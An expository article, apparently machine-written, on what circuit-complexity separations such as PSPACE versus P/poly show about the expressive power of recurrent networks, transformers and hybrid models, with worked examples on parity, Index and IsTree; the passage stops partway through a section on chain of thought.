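# What Circuit-Complexity Separations Such as PSPACE versus P/poly Can and Cannot Tell Us About Neural Networks

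## Complexity classes, circuits and network models

Circuit complexity, a branch of theoretical computer science, measures how many logic gates are needed to solve a problem and how many layers they must form. Researchers applied it to simple neural networks in the 1990s, and since about 2020 they have applied it to the transformer, the design behind almost all current large language models. A typical theorem states that design A can solve some problem that design B cannot, whatever the values of B's weights (the numbers that training sets). Many of these theorems are conditional on an unproved statement of complexity theory, such as "PSPACE is not contained in P/poly".

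The theorems concern expressivity, or what a design can compute under some setting of its weights, whether or not training finds that setting. *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?*, a survey by Strobl, Merrill and colleagues (2024), calls expressivity a prerequisite for trainability, since training cannot find weights that do not exist.

### Problems and programs

A decision problem is a yes-or-no question about a string of bits, such as whether it contains an odd number of 1s. Papers in this area often say "language" instead, meaning the set of strings for which the answer is yes. Complexity theory sorts decision problems by how fast the computing resources needed to solve them grow with the input length n.

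The classes L, P and PSPACE concern ordinary computer programs. L contains the problems that a program can solve with working memory proportional to log n, not counting the read-only input. This is enough for a few counters and pointers into the input. P contains the problems that a program can solve in polynomial time, at most about nᵏ steps for some fixed k. PSPACE contains the problems that a program can solve with memory polynomial in n, however long it runs. A standard example is deciding whether a formula such as "for every x there is a y such that for every z ..." is true, where each variable is either true or false. A program can try all the values recursively, storing only the current ones, but it may need around 2ⁿ steps. Every other problem in PSPACE translates efficiently into this one, which makes it "PSPACE-complete".

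L lies inside P because a program with logarithmic memory has only polynomially many distinct states. If it returned to an earlier state, it would loop forever, so a program that halts must do so within polynomial time. P lies inside PSPACE because a program can use at most one new memory cell per step.

### Circuits

A Boolean circuit is a network of AND, OR and NOT gates without loops. It takes bits as input, and a single gate outputs the answer. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the largest number of gates that a signal can pass through on its way to the output. The fan-in of a gate is the number of wires entering it. Each circuit has a fixed number of input wires, so it handles inputs of only one length. Solving a problem for inputs of every length requires a circuit family, with one circuit Cₙ for each input length n.

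AC0 contains the problems that circuit families of polynomial size and constant depth can solve using AND and OR gates with any number of inputs. TC0 also allows majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1. NC1 allows depth proportional to log n, but its gates have at most two inputs.

A family is uniform if one efficient program can produce Cₙ for every n, and non-uniform if one may choose each Cₙ freely. For uniform families, the circuit classes and the program classes fall into a single line:

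AC0 ⊊ TC0 ⊆ NC1 ⊆ L ⊆ P ⊆ PSPACE

The symbol ⊊ marks a strict inclusion, where the larger class contains a problem the smaller one lacks. AC0 is strictly smaller than TC0 because neither majority nor parity (the odd-number-of-1s problem) has AC0 circuits. The other steps are written with ⊆ because they are not known to be strict. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) notes that even TC0 = P remains possible. A program with substantially more memory can solve more problems, so L and PSPACE differ. At least one of the steps L ⊆ P and P ⊆ PSPACE is therefore strict, but nobody has shown which. The class NP, whose yes-answers have short proofs that a program can check quickly, sits between P and PSPACE. A proof that P ≠ NP would also prove P ≠ PSPACE, but *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Fortnow, 2026) still described P versus NP as open on 3 December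 2026.

### Advice and P/poly

P/poly contains the problems that polynomial-size circuit families can solve when the circuit for each input length can be chosen freely. Equivalently, it contains the problems that a polynomial-time program can solve when it receives advice, which is extra information supplied with the input. The advice can depend only on the input's length n, and its own length must be polynomial in n.

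Primality testing gives a practical example of advice. The Miller–Rabin test tries to show that a number is composite by running a quick calculation with a smaller number, called a witness, but a poorly chosen witness can miss a composite number. For numbers of up to 32 bits, the witnesses 2, 7 and 61 together expose every composite. These three witnesses are advice because someone has to find them only once, and they then work for every input of that size.

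A program with advice can simulate a circuit family by taking a description of Cₙ as its advice and evaluating the gates in order. Conversely, a circuit can simulate a program with advice that runs for T steps. In a grid whose rows list the contents of the program's memory after each step, each cell depends on only a few cells in the row above, so a small group of gates can compute it, and about T² such groups compute the whole grid. The advice is the same for all inputs of length n, so the circuit can include it as constants.

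P/poly contains some undecidable problems because the circuit for each input length can be chosen freely. If the answer to a problem depends only on the length of the input, one bit of advice per length is enough to solve it, even if no program can compute that bit. Undecidable problems lie outside PSPACE, so P/poly is not contained in PSPACE. It is still unknown whether every PSPACE problem has polynomial-size circuits.

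If PSPACE ⊄ P/poly, then P ≠ PSPACE, because P/poly contains P and would therefore contain PSPACE if the two classes were equal. The converse is not known. Even if P ≠ PSPACE, every PSPACE problem could still have small circuits, one for each input length, that no efficient program can find. A theorem that assumes PSPACE ⊄ P/poly therefore relies on a stronger assumption than P ≠ PSPACE. Most complexity theorists believe this stronger assumption, but the large batch of AI-written mathematics that OpenAI released in October 2026 did not include a proof of it. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, noted that the batch lacked even a proof that NEXP ⊄ P/poly, which would have followed from a proof that PSPACE ⊄ P/poly because NEXP contains PSPACE.

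### Recurrent networks, transformers and chain of thought

A recurrent network reads its input one token at a time, where a token may be a bit, a character or a piece of a word. It keeps a memory h of fixed size and updates it by the same rule at every step, hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, xₜ), where xₜ is the new token. The network computes its answer from the final memory hₙ, so any information about earlier tokens that affects the answer must fit into h.

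A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that also encodes the token's position, and passes these vectors through a fixed number of layers. In each layer, it computes a score sᵢⱼ for every pair of positions i and j. For each i, it converts the scores into weights that sum to 1, usually by the softmax rule αᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ), and takes the weighted average Σⱼ αᵢⱼvⱼ of vectors vⱼ computed at the positions j. This operation is called attention. A small network then transforms the result at each position separately. All positions in a layer can be processed in parallel, so the number of sequential stages depends only on the number of layers, not on the number of tokens.

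Theorists often replace softmax with something easier to analyse. Unique-hard attention puts all the weight on one top-scoring position, while average-hard attention shares it equally among the positions that tie for the top score. This choice affects what one can prove, and so does numerical precision. If a transformer averages over all n tokens, each gets weight 1/n, and arithmetic that keeps 8 binary digits after the point rounds that weight to zero once n passes 512. Most theorems therefore assume log precision, where the number of bits in each number is proportional to log n. Unlimited precision makes the model too powerful, since a single number could then store an entire input.

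With chain of thought, a transformer repeatedly writes a token, appends it to the input and runs again before it answers. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that log-precision transformers recognise only problems in TC0 without chain of thought, but recognise exactly the problems in P with average-hard attention and polynomially many written tokens.

### The parity of eight bits

Take the string 10110110, which has five 1s, so its parity is 1.

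The natural circuit for parity is a tree of XOR gates, where XOR outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. For the eight bits here, the tree has seven XOR gates in three layers, which output 1, 0, 1, 1, then 1, 0, and finally 1. Four ordinary gates can compute each XOR as (a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b), at depth three, so the whole circuit has 28 gates and depth nine. For n bits, with n a power of two, the same tree has 4(n − 1) gates and depth 3 log₂ n, so parity is in NC1.

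A recurrent network needs one bit of memory, h, to compute the parity of a bit string. It starts with h = 0 and replaces h with h XOR x as it reads each bit x. Two ReLU units are enough for this update, because h XOR x equals ReLU(h + x) − 2·ReLU(h + x − 1), where ReLU(z) is the larger of z and 0. The same weights work for strings of every length.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
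| Input bit | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Parity so far | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The bottom row lists the successive contents of the recurrent network's memory. A transformer could write the same sequence as its chain of thought, using the text as its memory. To produce the t-th token, it has to look up the t-th input bit and the token it wrote last, and take their XOR.

Majority gates allow a shallower circuit. With constant inputs added, a majority gate can test whether at least k of the bits are 1. Exactly k bits are 1 when the test for k passes and the test for k + 1 fails, so a final OR over k = 1, 3, 5, 7 gives the parity. The depth stays the same however many bits there are, so parity is in TC0. A constant number of layers could therefore suffice for parity in principle, although log-depth trees and step-by-step memory are convenient. Strobl and colleagues recount that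 Chiang and Cholak constructed transformers that recognise parity without chain of thought.

### From network to circuit

The general translation works the same way for a fixed input length n and a network with fixed weights. Every number inside the network has a bounded number of bits, so a fixed number of wires can carry it. The weights become constants. Each addition, multiplication or comparison becomes a small circuit, and joining these circuits in the order the network performs the operations gives the full circuit. Its size and depth can be calculated from the network's layout.

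A recurrent network becomes n copies of the circuit for f in a row. If each copy has size s and depth d, the whole circuit has size about ns and depth about nd. In the parity example, this is a line of eight XORs, whereas the tree has three layers. In a transformer, each layer computes a score for every pair of positions, which takes about n² small circuits in parallel, and the depth is the number of layers times a constant. Averaging n numbers of log n bits each requires majority gates, which is why log-precision transformers are in TC0. Unique-hard attention selects one position instead of averaging, so AND, OR and NOT gates are enough, and transformers that use it are in AC0.

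Writing a chain of thought of T tokens takes T runs of the transformer, and stacking them gives a circuit about T times as deep as a single run. If T is polynomial in n, the circuit's size stays polynomial, so the whole computation is in P/poly. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) gives a shallower circuit for the case where T is proportional to log n. The network then has only polynomially many possible transcripts (n² of them with two possible tokens and T = 2 log₂ n), and the circuit checks them all in parallel. Because each candidate transcript is already written out in full, the circuit can check all its tokens at the same time, each against the ones before it. An AND gate combines each transcript's checks with a test that the transcript ends in "yes", and one OR gate combines the results for all the transcripts. If a single step has depth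 d and size p, and there are M transcripts, the circuit has depth at most d + 2 and size about M(T + 1)p. A log-precision transformer that writes a logarithmic number of tokens is therefore still in TC0.

The translation proves only that circuits of a certain kind can compute whatever the network computes. The circuits may be able to compute more. For example, according to Kolaitis and Sengupta, Barceló and colleagues found problems in AC0 that no unique-hard-attention transformer recognises.

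### The two halves of a separation

To prove that design A can do something design B cannot, one picks a problem and proves two things about it. The construction exhibits weights with which A solves the problem. The lower bound establishes that B fails under every setting of its weights. Constructions can be as simple as the one-bit memory for parity. Lower bounds are harder, because there are infinitely many settings to rule out, and this is where the translation into circuits earns its keep: it places everything B could ever compute inside one circuit class, and it remains only to find a problem outside that class. (The terms vary. Strobl and colleagues use "lower bound" for a construction, because it bounds a design's power from below, and "upper bound" for an impossibility result.)

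Parity separates recurrent networks from transformers with unique-hard attention, without any unproved assumption. A recurrent network can compute parity with one bit of memory. Transformers with unique-hard attention can compute only functions in AC0, which does not contain parity.

Parity lies in TC0, so it doesn't help prove limits on log-precision transformers with softmax attention. A harder problem is to decide whether a sequence of shuffles of five objects returns every object to its starting place. A recurrent network can solve it by storing which of the 120 possible arrangements is current, which takes seven bits. Barrington proved in 1989 that this problem is as hard as any in NC1, so if TC0 ≠ NC1, no log-precision transformer without chain of thought can solve it at all lengths. This limit on transformers is conditional because nobody has proved that TC0 and NC1 differ, but the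 recurrent network's solution doesn't depend on that assumption.

Both halves must also use the same definition of success. Hahn proved in 2020 that softmax transformers cannot generate parity if small changes inside the network may have only proportionately small effects and the network's error must vanish on long strings. Chiang and Cholak's constructions are consistent with this result because each gives up one of these requirements.

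In the shuffling example, the recurrent network does better than the transformer. When both designs are allowed a chain of thought, however, *RNNs are not Transformers (Yet)* (2024) reports a one-sided gap in the transformer's favour.

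## Recurrent networks and the assumption that PSPACE is not in P/poly

That one-sided gap is one of several results in *RNNs are not Transformers (Yet)*, in which Wen, Dang and Lyu study how much a chain of thought helps recurrent networks. Their first theorem assumes that PSPACE ⊄ P/poly, which is unproved. Under that assumption, there is a problem that small recurrent networks can solve with a chain of thought of polynomial length but not without one. Their other theorems need no unproved assumption. Several concern tasks that a small recurrent network cannot do with a chain of thought of any length, such as recalling an arbitrary token from a long text.

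### What counts as a small network

Wen, Dang and Lyu measure a recurrent network in three ways. The parameter size P is the total number of bits in its weights. The memory size M is the number of bits in the memory h. The circuit size C is the number of bit operations in one update of h. A network is "constant-size" if the number of weights and the number of entries in h stay fixed as the input length n grows, and each of these numbers has log precision. P, M and C are then all O(log n), meaning at most some constant times log n. (The bound on C is a little optimistic, since multiplying two numbers of log n bits by the school method takes about (log n)² bit operations. The proof works just as well if C is any fixed power of log n.)

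For an input of n = 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 tokens, log₂ n is 20. A constant-size network with ten memory entries of 20 bits each would carry 200 bits through the text. The number of bits per entry has to grow slowly with n because writing down even one position in the input takes log₂ n bits.

The theorem concerns a family of networks, one for each n, whose weights may vary with n. A family solves a problem if, on every input, the network's most probable token is the right answer. With a chain of thought, the network may generate any tokens before its answer.

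The theorem's construction and its impossibility result use different kinds of recurrent network, which makes both results stronger. Wen, Dang and Lyu use linear recurrent networks for the construction. The layers of these networks update their memory by hₜ = Ahₜ₋₁ + Bxₜ, with fixed matrices A and B, and the networks apply a small feed-forward network at each position between these updates. The impossibility result allows any update rule, so it also covers Mamba, RWKV and other recent recurrent designs.

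### A hard problem at the end of a long input

Some problems in PSPACE need memory n², n³ or more on inputs of length n, which is far too much for a constant-size network. The proof therefore starts with a problem that a program can solve using memory proportional to n, but that has no polynomial-size circuits. Such a problem exists if PSPACE ⊄ P/poly.

To see why, suppose that every such linear-memory problem did have polynomial-size circuits. Take any problem in PSPACE, solved by a program that uses, say, n³ bits of memory on inputs of length n. If we append n³ ones to each input, the program needs no more memory than before, but that memory is now linear in the input length. By the supposition, the padded problem has polynomial-size circuits. Fixing the padding wires at 1 turns these into circuits for the original problem, with size polynomial in n + n³ and therefore in n. The same argument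 works for every problem in PSPACE, so PSPACE would lie in P/poly, contrary to the assumption.

The quantified-formula problem from the previous section is an example. Its recursive program needs only memory linear in the length of the formula. The problem is also PSPACE-complete, so it has polynomial-size circuits only if every problem in PSPACE does. H will denote this problem or any other with these two properties.

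The next step pads a very short instance of H with zeros to make a long input. For each input length n, let m be log₂ n, rounded down. An input to the new problem is n − m zeros followed by a string x of m bits, and the answer is "yes" exactly when x is a yes-instance of H. At n = 2²⁰, the network reads 1,048,556 zeros and then the 20 bits of x.

A constant-size network with a chain of thought can solve this problem by simulating the program for H. It stores the 20 bits as they arrive. It then keeps the program's entire memory, on the order of 20 bits, in h, along with the program's internal state and the memory cell it is working on. At each step of the program, the network looks up what to do in a table built into its weights. It writes tokens for the new state, the cell's new content and the direction to move, then reads them back and updates h. Wen, Dang and Lyu describe this simulation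 in a few sentences, without specifying the individual weights.

The simulation's running time can be exponential in m, which is 20 here, but it is at most polynomial in n, which is about a million. A program with s bits of memory and q internal states can be in at most q·s·2ˢ different situations, where the factor s counts the cells it may be working on. A program that halts never repeats a situation, so s = 20 and q = 10 allow about 210 million steps, or roughly n¹·⁴. With s = 40, the limit is about 4.4 × 10¹⁴, or roughly n²·⁴. In general, if s is a constant a times m, then 2ˢ is at most nᵃ, so the number of steps is polynomial in n.

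Without a chain of thought, the network has to answer as soon as it has read the last bit. It makes the first n − m of its n updates before any part of x arrives, so at that point h is the same for every input of length n. A circuit that starts with this value of h as constants, applies m copies of the update circuit and then reads off the answer therefore solves H on inputs of m bits. Its size is about mC, which is polynomial in m because C is O(log n) and m is about log n. At n = 2²⁰, an update circuit of 1,000 gates would give a circuit of about 20,000 gates. If constant-size networks could solve the new problem for every n, H would have polynomial-size circuits for every m, but H was chosen because it has no such circuits.

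This argument depends on the zeros coming first. If the 20 bits came before the zeros, the network would have more than a million updates left after seeing x, and it could use them to run the simulation without a chain of thought. The translated circuit would then contain more than a million copies of the update, a number exponential in m, so there would be no contradiction. In this theorem, a chain of thought gives the network time to compute after it has seen x.

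The proof also doesn't identify an input length at which the small networks fail. They must fail at infinitely many lengths, because larger circuits could handle any finite number of exceptions, but a constant-size network might still succeed at n = 2²⁰.

### Why the separating problem is not hard for PSPACE

Although the assumption is about PSPACE, the separating problem is easy relative to its full input length n. A program can solve H with memory proportional to m, which is logarithmic in n, so the separating problem lies in L, near the bottom of the line of classes in the previous section.

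An even simpler solution is a lookup table. For a given n there are only 2ᵐ ≤ n possible strings x, so one bit per string is enough to store every answer. At n = 2²⁰ the table takes 1,048,576 bits, or 128 KiB. The table can be written as a circuit with one AND gate for each yes-string and an OR gate to combine them. This circuit has constant depth and size polynomial in n, so the problem is in non-uniform AC0. A recurrent network with a few megabytes of weights could store the table and answer without a chain of thought. The theorem excludes this solution only because a constant-size network has O(log n) bits of weights.

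A constant-size recurrent network also cannot go beyond logarithmic memory by writing more text, because it carries everything forward in h and never rereads what it wrote. A program that has the network's weights and stores h can therefore reproduce the run with O(log n) bits of memory, adding a counter if the update rule depends on the position. *Chain-of-Thought and Compressed Looped Transformers* (2026) gives the same kind of bound for a transformer that repeatedly passes a compressed memory through its layers. With M bits of compressed memory and T rounds, such a transformer uses O(M + log n + log T) bits of memory.

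The theorem therefore gives no reason to think that small recurrent networks can solve PSPACE problems whose instances fill the input. The theorem uses PSPACE only for the 20-bit core. A running time of 2²⁰ steps is exponential in the length of that core but linear in the length of the million-token input.

### Why P ≠ PSPACE would not be enough

The argument does not work if we assume only the weaker statement P ≠ PSPACE, because the circuit for H contains two things that depend on m and that an efficient program may be unable to compute. These are the weights, which the theorem lets us choose freely for each n, and the value of h after the zeros.

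Even if P ≠ PSPACE, H could have small circuits that no efficient program can find. A small network that solved the new problem without a chain of thought would then not contradict P ≠ PSPACE, because the circuit extracted from it could be one of these. The proof would no longer rule out that constant-size networks solve the problem, but it wouldn't show that they do.

Requiring the same weights for every n would not repair the argument. The circuit still needs the value of h after n − m zeros, and the direct way to find it is to run the network for n − m updates. The number of updates is exponential in m, so a program that runs in time polynomial in m cannot perform them all. Such a program could use h if it were supplied as advice, which the definition allows because h has only O(m) bits and is the same for every x. The million zeros let the network do a long calculation about the input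 length before it reads the 20-bit question, and P ≠ PSPACE does not limit what a program can do when given the result of such a calculation.

### Looking up a token

The unconditional theorems concern much more familiar tasks. In Index, the network reads n tokens and then a number i, and must output the i-th token. In associative recall, it reads a sequence and then a query token, and must output the token that followed the query token earlier. Wen, Dang and Lyu also treat a version in which the query is a short phrase, and a counting task in which the network must decide whether a given token has occurred more than t times. They prove that, for large enough n, a recurrent network whose memory grows more slowly than n, written o(n) bits, cannot solve any of these tasks, even with a chain of thought of any length. Constant-size transformers can solve all of them without a chain of thought.

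The proof comes from communication complexity, which studies how many bits people must exchange to compute something when each of them holds part of the input. Alice has a string of n bits, and Bob has a position i and wants to know the i-th bit. Alice may send Bob one message, but she doesn't know i. Her message must have at least n bits. If it had fewer, there would be fewer possible messages than strings, so two different strings would produce the same message. When i is a position where those two strings differ, Bob would give the same answer for both and be wrong for one of them.

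A recurrent network for Index would give Alice and Bob a way to do this. Alice runs the network on her string and sends Bob the memory h. Bob runs the network from h with i as the next token and reads the answer at the end of its chain of thought. If the network is always right, Bob is too, so h must have at least n bits. The chain of thought doesn't lower this bound, because Bob produces all of it from h and i, and so it cannot recover a bit that is missing from h. For a string of 2²⁰ bits, the network needs at least 1,048,576 bits of memory, compared with the 200 bits of the constant-size network above.

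Allowing some mistakes does not change the picture much. If the network answers correctly for 90% of random strings and positions, a standard entropy calculation still requires about 0.53 bits of memory for each bit of the string. (The number is 1 minus the entropy of an event with probability 10%, which is 0.47 bits.)

The bound carries over to the other retrieval tasks because each can encode Index. For associative recall, Alice writes each position followed by a token for its bit, and Bob queries the network with the position he wants. This uses two tokens per bit, so recall from a sequence of n tokens requires at least n/2 bits. For counting, Alice lists only the positions that contain a 1, and Bob asks whether his position appears in the list.

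The order of the input matters here too. The bound applies when the question follows the text, as when a user pastes in a long document and then asks about it. If i came before the string, a network could count down from i as it read and store the token it reached, which takes little more than 20 bits at n = 2²⁰.

### Deciding whether a graph is a tree

Some tasks require retrieval even though they don't explicitly ask for it. One example is IsTree, in which the network reads a list of the edges of a graph with n nodes and decides whether the graph is a tree, meaning that exactly one path connects each pair of nodes. Wen, Dang and Lyu prove, again without any unproven assumption, that a recurrent network with o(n) bits of memory cannot solve this task with any chain of thought. The argument goes back to work by Henzinger and colleagues in 1998 on algorithms that read their input once.

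Alice now has a string of n − 2 bits. She draws one node for each bit and two extra nodes, the hubs. She connects each bit's node to the first hub if the bit is 0 and to the second if it is 1, which gives two separate stars. Bob chooses a position k and adds an edge between nodes k and k + 1.

If Alice's string is 0101, nodes 1 and 3 belong to the first star and nodes 2 and 4 to the second. Bob's edge between nodes 2 and 3 joins the stars, and the graph is a tree. If the string is 0110, nodes 2 and 3 both belong to the second star. The same edge then forms a triangle with that star's hub and leaves the two stars unconnected, so the graph is not a tree. In general, the graph is a tree exactly when bits k and k + 1 differ.

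A network that solves IsTree therefore lets Bob compare any two neighbouring bits. Together, these comparisons determine the string up to flipping every bit. At most two of Alice's 2ⁿ⁻² strings can share a message, so the network needs at least n − 3 bits of memory.

A constant-size transformer can solve IsTree by writing out a depth-first search of the graph, which takes O(n) tokens. At each step it uses attention to find the next edge in the original list, so it does not need to compress the graph into a small memory.

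There is no comparable task on which a recurrent network with a chain of thought beats every transformer with one. To prove this, Wen, Dang and Lyu construct a transformer that imitates a given recurrent network gate by gate. It writes the value of each gate in the update circuit as a token, using attention to look up earlier gate values, and then writes the token that the recurrent network would have written. If an update takes 1,000 gates, each token of the original chain of thought becomes 1,001 tokens. The transformer also needs O(C) parameters, so it grows somewhat with the circuit it imitates. The proof compares what the two designs can express and provides little information about their speed.

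### Writing while reading

In the proofs above, the network writes only after the whole input has arrived. Zubić, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Expressive Power and Limitations of Multi-Layer SSMs*, examine what happens if it can also write between input tokens. They study state-space models, which are recurrent networks where, for a fixed current input to the layer, the new memory is a linear function of the old memory plus a constant.

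Their test problem is function composition. The input gives a starting number a, followed by the tables of functions f₁, f₂, ..., f_K, each of which maps every number from 1 to N to a number in the same range. The answer is f_K(...f₂(f₁(a))...). An ordinary program needs only O(log N) bits of memory, because the tables arrive in the order it uses them. It stores the current number, reads the next table until it reaches the matching entry, and replaces the number with that entry's value.

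A state-space model with few layers can still fail to compose functions. If it has L layers, with d memory entries per layer and p bits per entry, then composing L + 3 functions requires d²p to be at least a constant times N/L³. Writing thought tokens after the input does not remove this bound. But if the model may write one thought token after each input token, a single layer with dp = O(log N) is enough, because the model can feed its latest result back before the next table entry arrives. The bound mainly restricts shallow models, since N/L³ is only 32 when N = 2²⁰ and L = 32.

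Writing earlier does not help with Index. The same paper proves that a state-space model that writes between input tokens can do no more than a one-pass algorithm with about the same amount of memory. Alice could run such an algorithm on her string and send Bob its memory, so the n-bit bound applies to it as well. Function composition was hard for the shallow model because of how results moved between its layers, not because the data were too large to store. In Index, the position of the requested bit comes after the string, so the network must already have stored the whole string.

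### Adding retrieval

If the network fails because it cannot go back to the text, the natural fix is to let it do so, but simple lookups by key are not enough. Suppose every second token in an Index problem is the same symbol, a star. If the network can look up only the token that follows a given token, it gets a star for every ordinary token and the same single token each time for the star, which it could have stored itself. Wen, Dang and Lyu use this example to prove that a constant-size recurrent network with key lookup still cannot solve Index.

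A more flexible search closes the gap. The network writes a search pattern between two special markers, and an outside program searches all the text so far and appends the result. To solve Index, the network writes a pattern that skips i − 1 tokens and returns the next one. With such searches and a chain of thought, constant-size linear recurrent networks can solve every problem in P. They do this by simulating an ordinary program, using the text as its memory. Whenever the simulated program changes a memory cell, the network writes the cell's address, its new content and the address again. To read a cell, it searches for the latest record with that address. The network needs to store only the simulated program's state and the current address, which takes O(log n) bits.

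A tool without a growing memory adds much less computational power. In *When Does Tool Use Increase the Expressive Power of Finite-Precision Recurrent Models?*, Zubić, Li and colleagues (2026) prove that if a tool has a fixed number of internal states and exchanges only a fixed set of messages with the network, a slightly larger network can do the same computation without it. A tool with 1,024 states adds the equivalent of about ten bits of memory. With a single unlimited tape that it can read, write and move along, the network can perform any computation that a program can.

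Attention can replace the search program by matching addresses to find the latest record of a cell. Wen, Dang and Lyu prove that a constant-size recurrent network with one transformer layer on top solves Index and the other retrieval tasks without a chain of thought. With a chain of thought, it solves IsTree in O(n log n) tokens and every problem in P in polynomially many, which is what Kolaitis and Sengupta report for transformers. These results do not contradict the bound for Alice and Bob, because an attention layer keeps a pair of vectors for every token it has read. To send the network's state, Alice would have to send all of those vectors too.

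A single attention layer is less powerful when the network must answer immediately. Eitan, Yehudai and Maron (2026), in *Improving the Expressive Power of Hybrid Sequence Models via Multi-Hop Retrieval*, analyse a block of recurrent layers with one attention layer among them, a pattern they find in Kimi K3, Gemma 3 and Nemotron 3 Ultra. They give the block the tables of two functions on n values, followed by a number x, and require it to output f₁(f₂(x)). The second lookup depends on the result of the first, but the block has only one attention layer. They prove that the block's capacity, roughly its width times its precision times the number of recurrent layers after the attention layer, must be at least a constant times √n.

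With a chain of thought, the network can write f₂(x) and use the same attention layer again, so constant size is enough. Even without a chain of thought, the √n bound is mild at practical sizes. A block 4,096 numbers wide, with 16 bits per number, has a capacity of at least 65,536. Ignoring the unknown constant, √n reaches that value only when each table has about four billion entries. Large models also stack many such blocks, while the theorem covers only one.

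### From memory bounds to actual networks

An engineer can insert the size of a real network into the unconditional bound, but not into the conditional theorem. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model with seven billion parameters and three consecutive recurrent layers for every attention layer. It compares the memory that different kinds of layer need for a text of 32,768 tokens, with each number stored in 16 bits. The last column below scales these figures to 2²⁰ tokens.

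| Type of layer | Memory at 32,768 tokens | Memory at 2²⁰ tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Attention with 32 key-value heads | 512 MiB | 16 GiB |
| Attention with 8 key-value heads | 128 MiB | 4 GiB |
| Attention to the last 4,096 tokens only | 16 MiB | 16 MiB |
| Recurrent layer (Gated DeltaNet) | 1.05 MiB | 1.05 MiB |

The recurrent layer stores about 550,000 numbers, or 8.8 million bits. A network whose only memory is this layer could not answer every possible lookup in a string of more than 8.8 million random bits. Random tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 carry about 16.6 bits each, so the limit is about 530,000 such tokens. The limit grows in proportion to the number of recurrent layers. Ordinary text is far from random, so a network could in principle store more of it in the same space. The bound also applies to layers that attend only to the last 4,096 tokens, because their memory stops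 growing too.

Trained networks start to fail well below these limits. Merrill and colleagues trained a small linear recurrent network to recall one bit from a list. Its accuracy was 83% for lists of 64 bits and 68% for lists of 128, where guessing gives 50%. Wen, Dang and Lyu trained recurrent networks with a chain of thought on IsTree, and accuracy dropped sharply as the graphs grew from 16 to 64 nodes. Yet the bound for 64 nodes is only 61 bits, which four 16-bit numbers can hold. Both results are in the direction the theory predicts, but the memory bound cannot explain them. The bound limits what any training method can achieve, but it does not guarantee that a trained network will succeed on problems within that limit.

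The conditional theorem doesn't allow comparable calculations. Its problem is artificial, and its proof doesn't establish how large an input must be before a given network fails. For design, it supports the general point that a recurrent network may need to keep computing after it has read the relevant data, even when all of those data fit easily in its memory. The retrieval theorems identify the opposite case, in which extra computing time doesn't help because the network no longer has the data. Later papers sometimes fail to distinguish these results. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026) uses the phrase "under mild complexity assumptions" to introduce both the advantage of a chain of thought for recurrent networks and their remaining disadvantage against transformers, but only the advantage needs such an assumption. The bounds for Index and IsTree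 would still hold if PSPACE ⊂ P/poly.

One task from Merrill and colleagues combines both kinds of limit. The input contains a list of n bits, five pointers into the list and a sequence of swaps that exchange the pointers. The network must output the bit that the first pointer refers to after all the swaps. A short computer program poses this problem whenever it swaps some variables and then uses one of them to read from a list. A recurrent network can follow the swaps but cannot store the list once it is long enough, and this is proved without any assumption. A transformer can look up the bit, but following the swaps is the shuffling problem from the previous section, where the limit is conditional. A hybrid with recurrent and attention layers can do both, in either order. It can work out the final pointer and look up its bit, or fetch all five bits first and then apply the swaps to them.

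## Conditional and unconditional separations for transformers and generative models

The claim that a transformer cannot follow a long sequence of swaps without a chain of thought depends on a theorem that everything a log-precision transformer computes in one pass is in TC0, and on a conjecture that the swapping problem is outside TC0. Other choices of arithmetic, depth or generative model lead to other theorems, some of which require no conjecture.

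### What one pass can compute

Merrill and Sabharwal proved the TC0 bound in 2023. Most operations in a layer need no majority gates. For example, the product of two log₂ n-bit numbers depends on only 2 log₂ n bits, so it can be stored in a lookup table with n² rows. A constant-depth circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates can implement this table.

Sums over all positions are harder. Suppose 1,024 positions each contribute a ten-bit number, so the total is below 2²⁰. The majority-gate circuit for parity extends to this case. For each k, its test now receives the lowest bit of each number on one wire, the next bit on two, the next on four, and so on up to 512 for the highest bit. The tests for all k up to about a million together determine the total, and ORs over k give its binary digits. In general, about n² gates with about n² wires each suffice, and a fixed number of transformer layers gives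 a circuit of fixed depth and polynomial size.

This argument adds the numbers exactly and rounds once at the end, whereas computers usually round after every addition. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that the difference can be large. The 16-bit number format of the language model Llama 2 has no number between 256 and 258, so 256 + 1 rounds back to 256 and a running count of ones never gets past 256. Li and colleagues prove that the TC0 bound still holds with rounding at every step if the numbers are fixed-point with log precision. They leave open the case of floating-point numbers, which real models use.

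The count that sticks at 256 also explains why constant precision lowers the class to AC0. With a fixed number of bits, a running total has a fixed number of possible values. Rounded addition preserves order: if one total is at least as large as another, it still is after both receive the same new term. So if a string of terms raises the total from a to b, adding the same string again leaves it at b or higher, never back at a. The total therefore cannot alternate between "odd so far" and "even so far". Automata theorists call such a process counter-free, and a classical theorem places every counter-free process in AC0. Li and colleagues conclude that a constant-precision transformer computes only AC0 functions in one pass, even if its width (the length of its vectors) grows polynomially with n. Parity is outside AC0, so no such transformer computes it for every input length, and this limit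 does not depend on any conjecture.

The result assumes that overflowing totals stay at the largest representable value, as London and Kanade (2025) note in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*. If totals wrapped around to the smallest value instead, they could cycle, and the AC0 bound would fail. A 32-bit floating-point count stops increasing only at 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million, so for most inputs log precision better describes hardware that adds in 32 bits.

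### Evaluating a circuit gate by gate

A chain of thought takes transformers beyond both classes. Feng and colleagues showed in 2023 that it lets them solve tasks, including some dynamic-programming problems, that, under standard assumptions, they could not solve directly. For any circuit family of polynomial size T, Li and colleagues then constructed transformers with a fixed number of layers and constant precision that evaluate the circuits by writing about T tokens.

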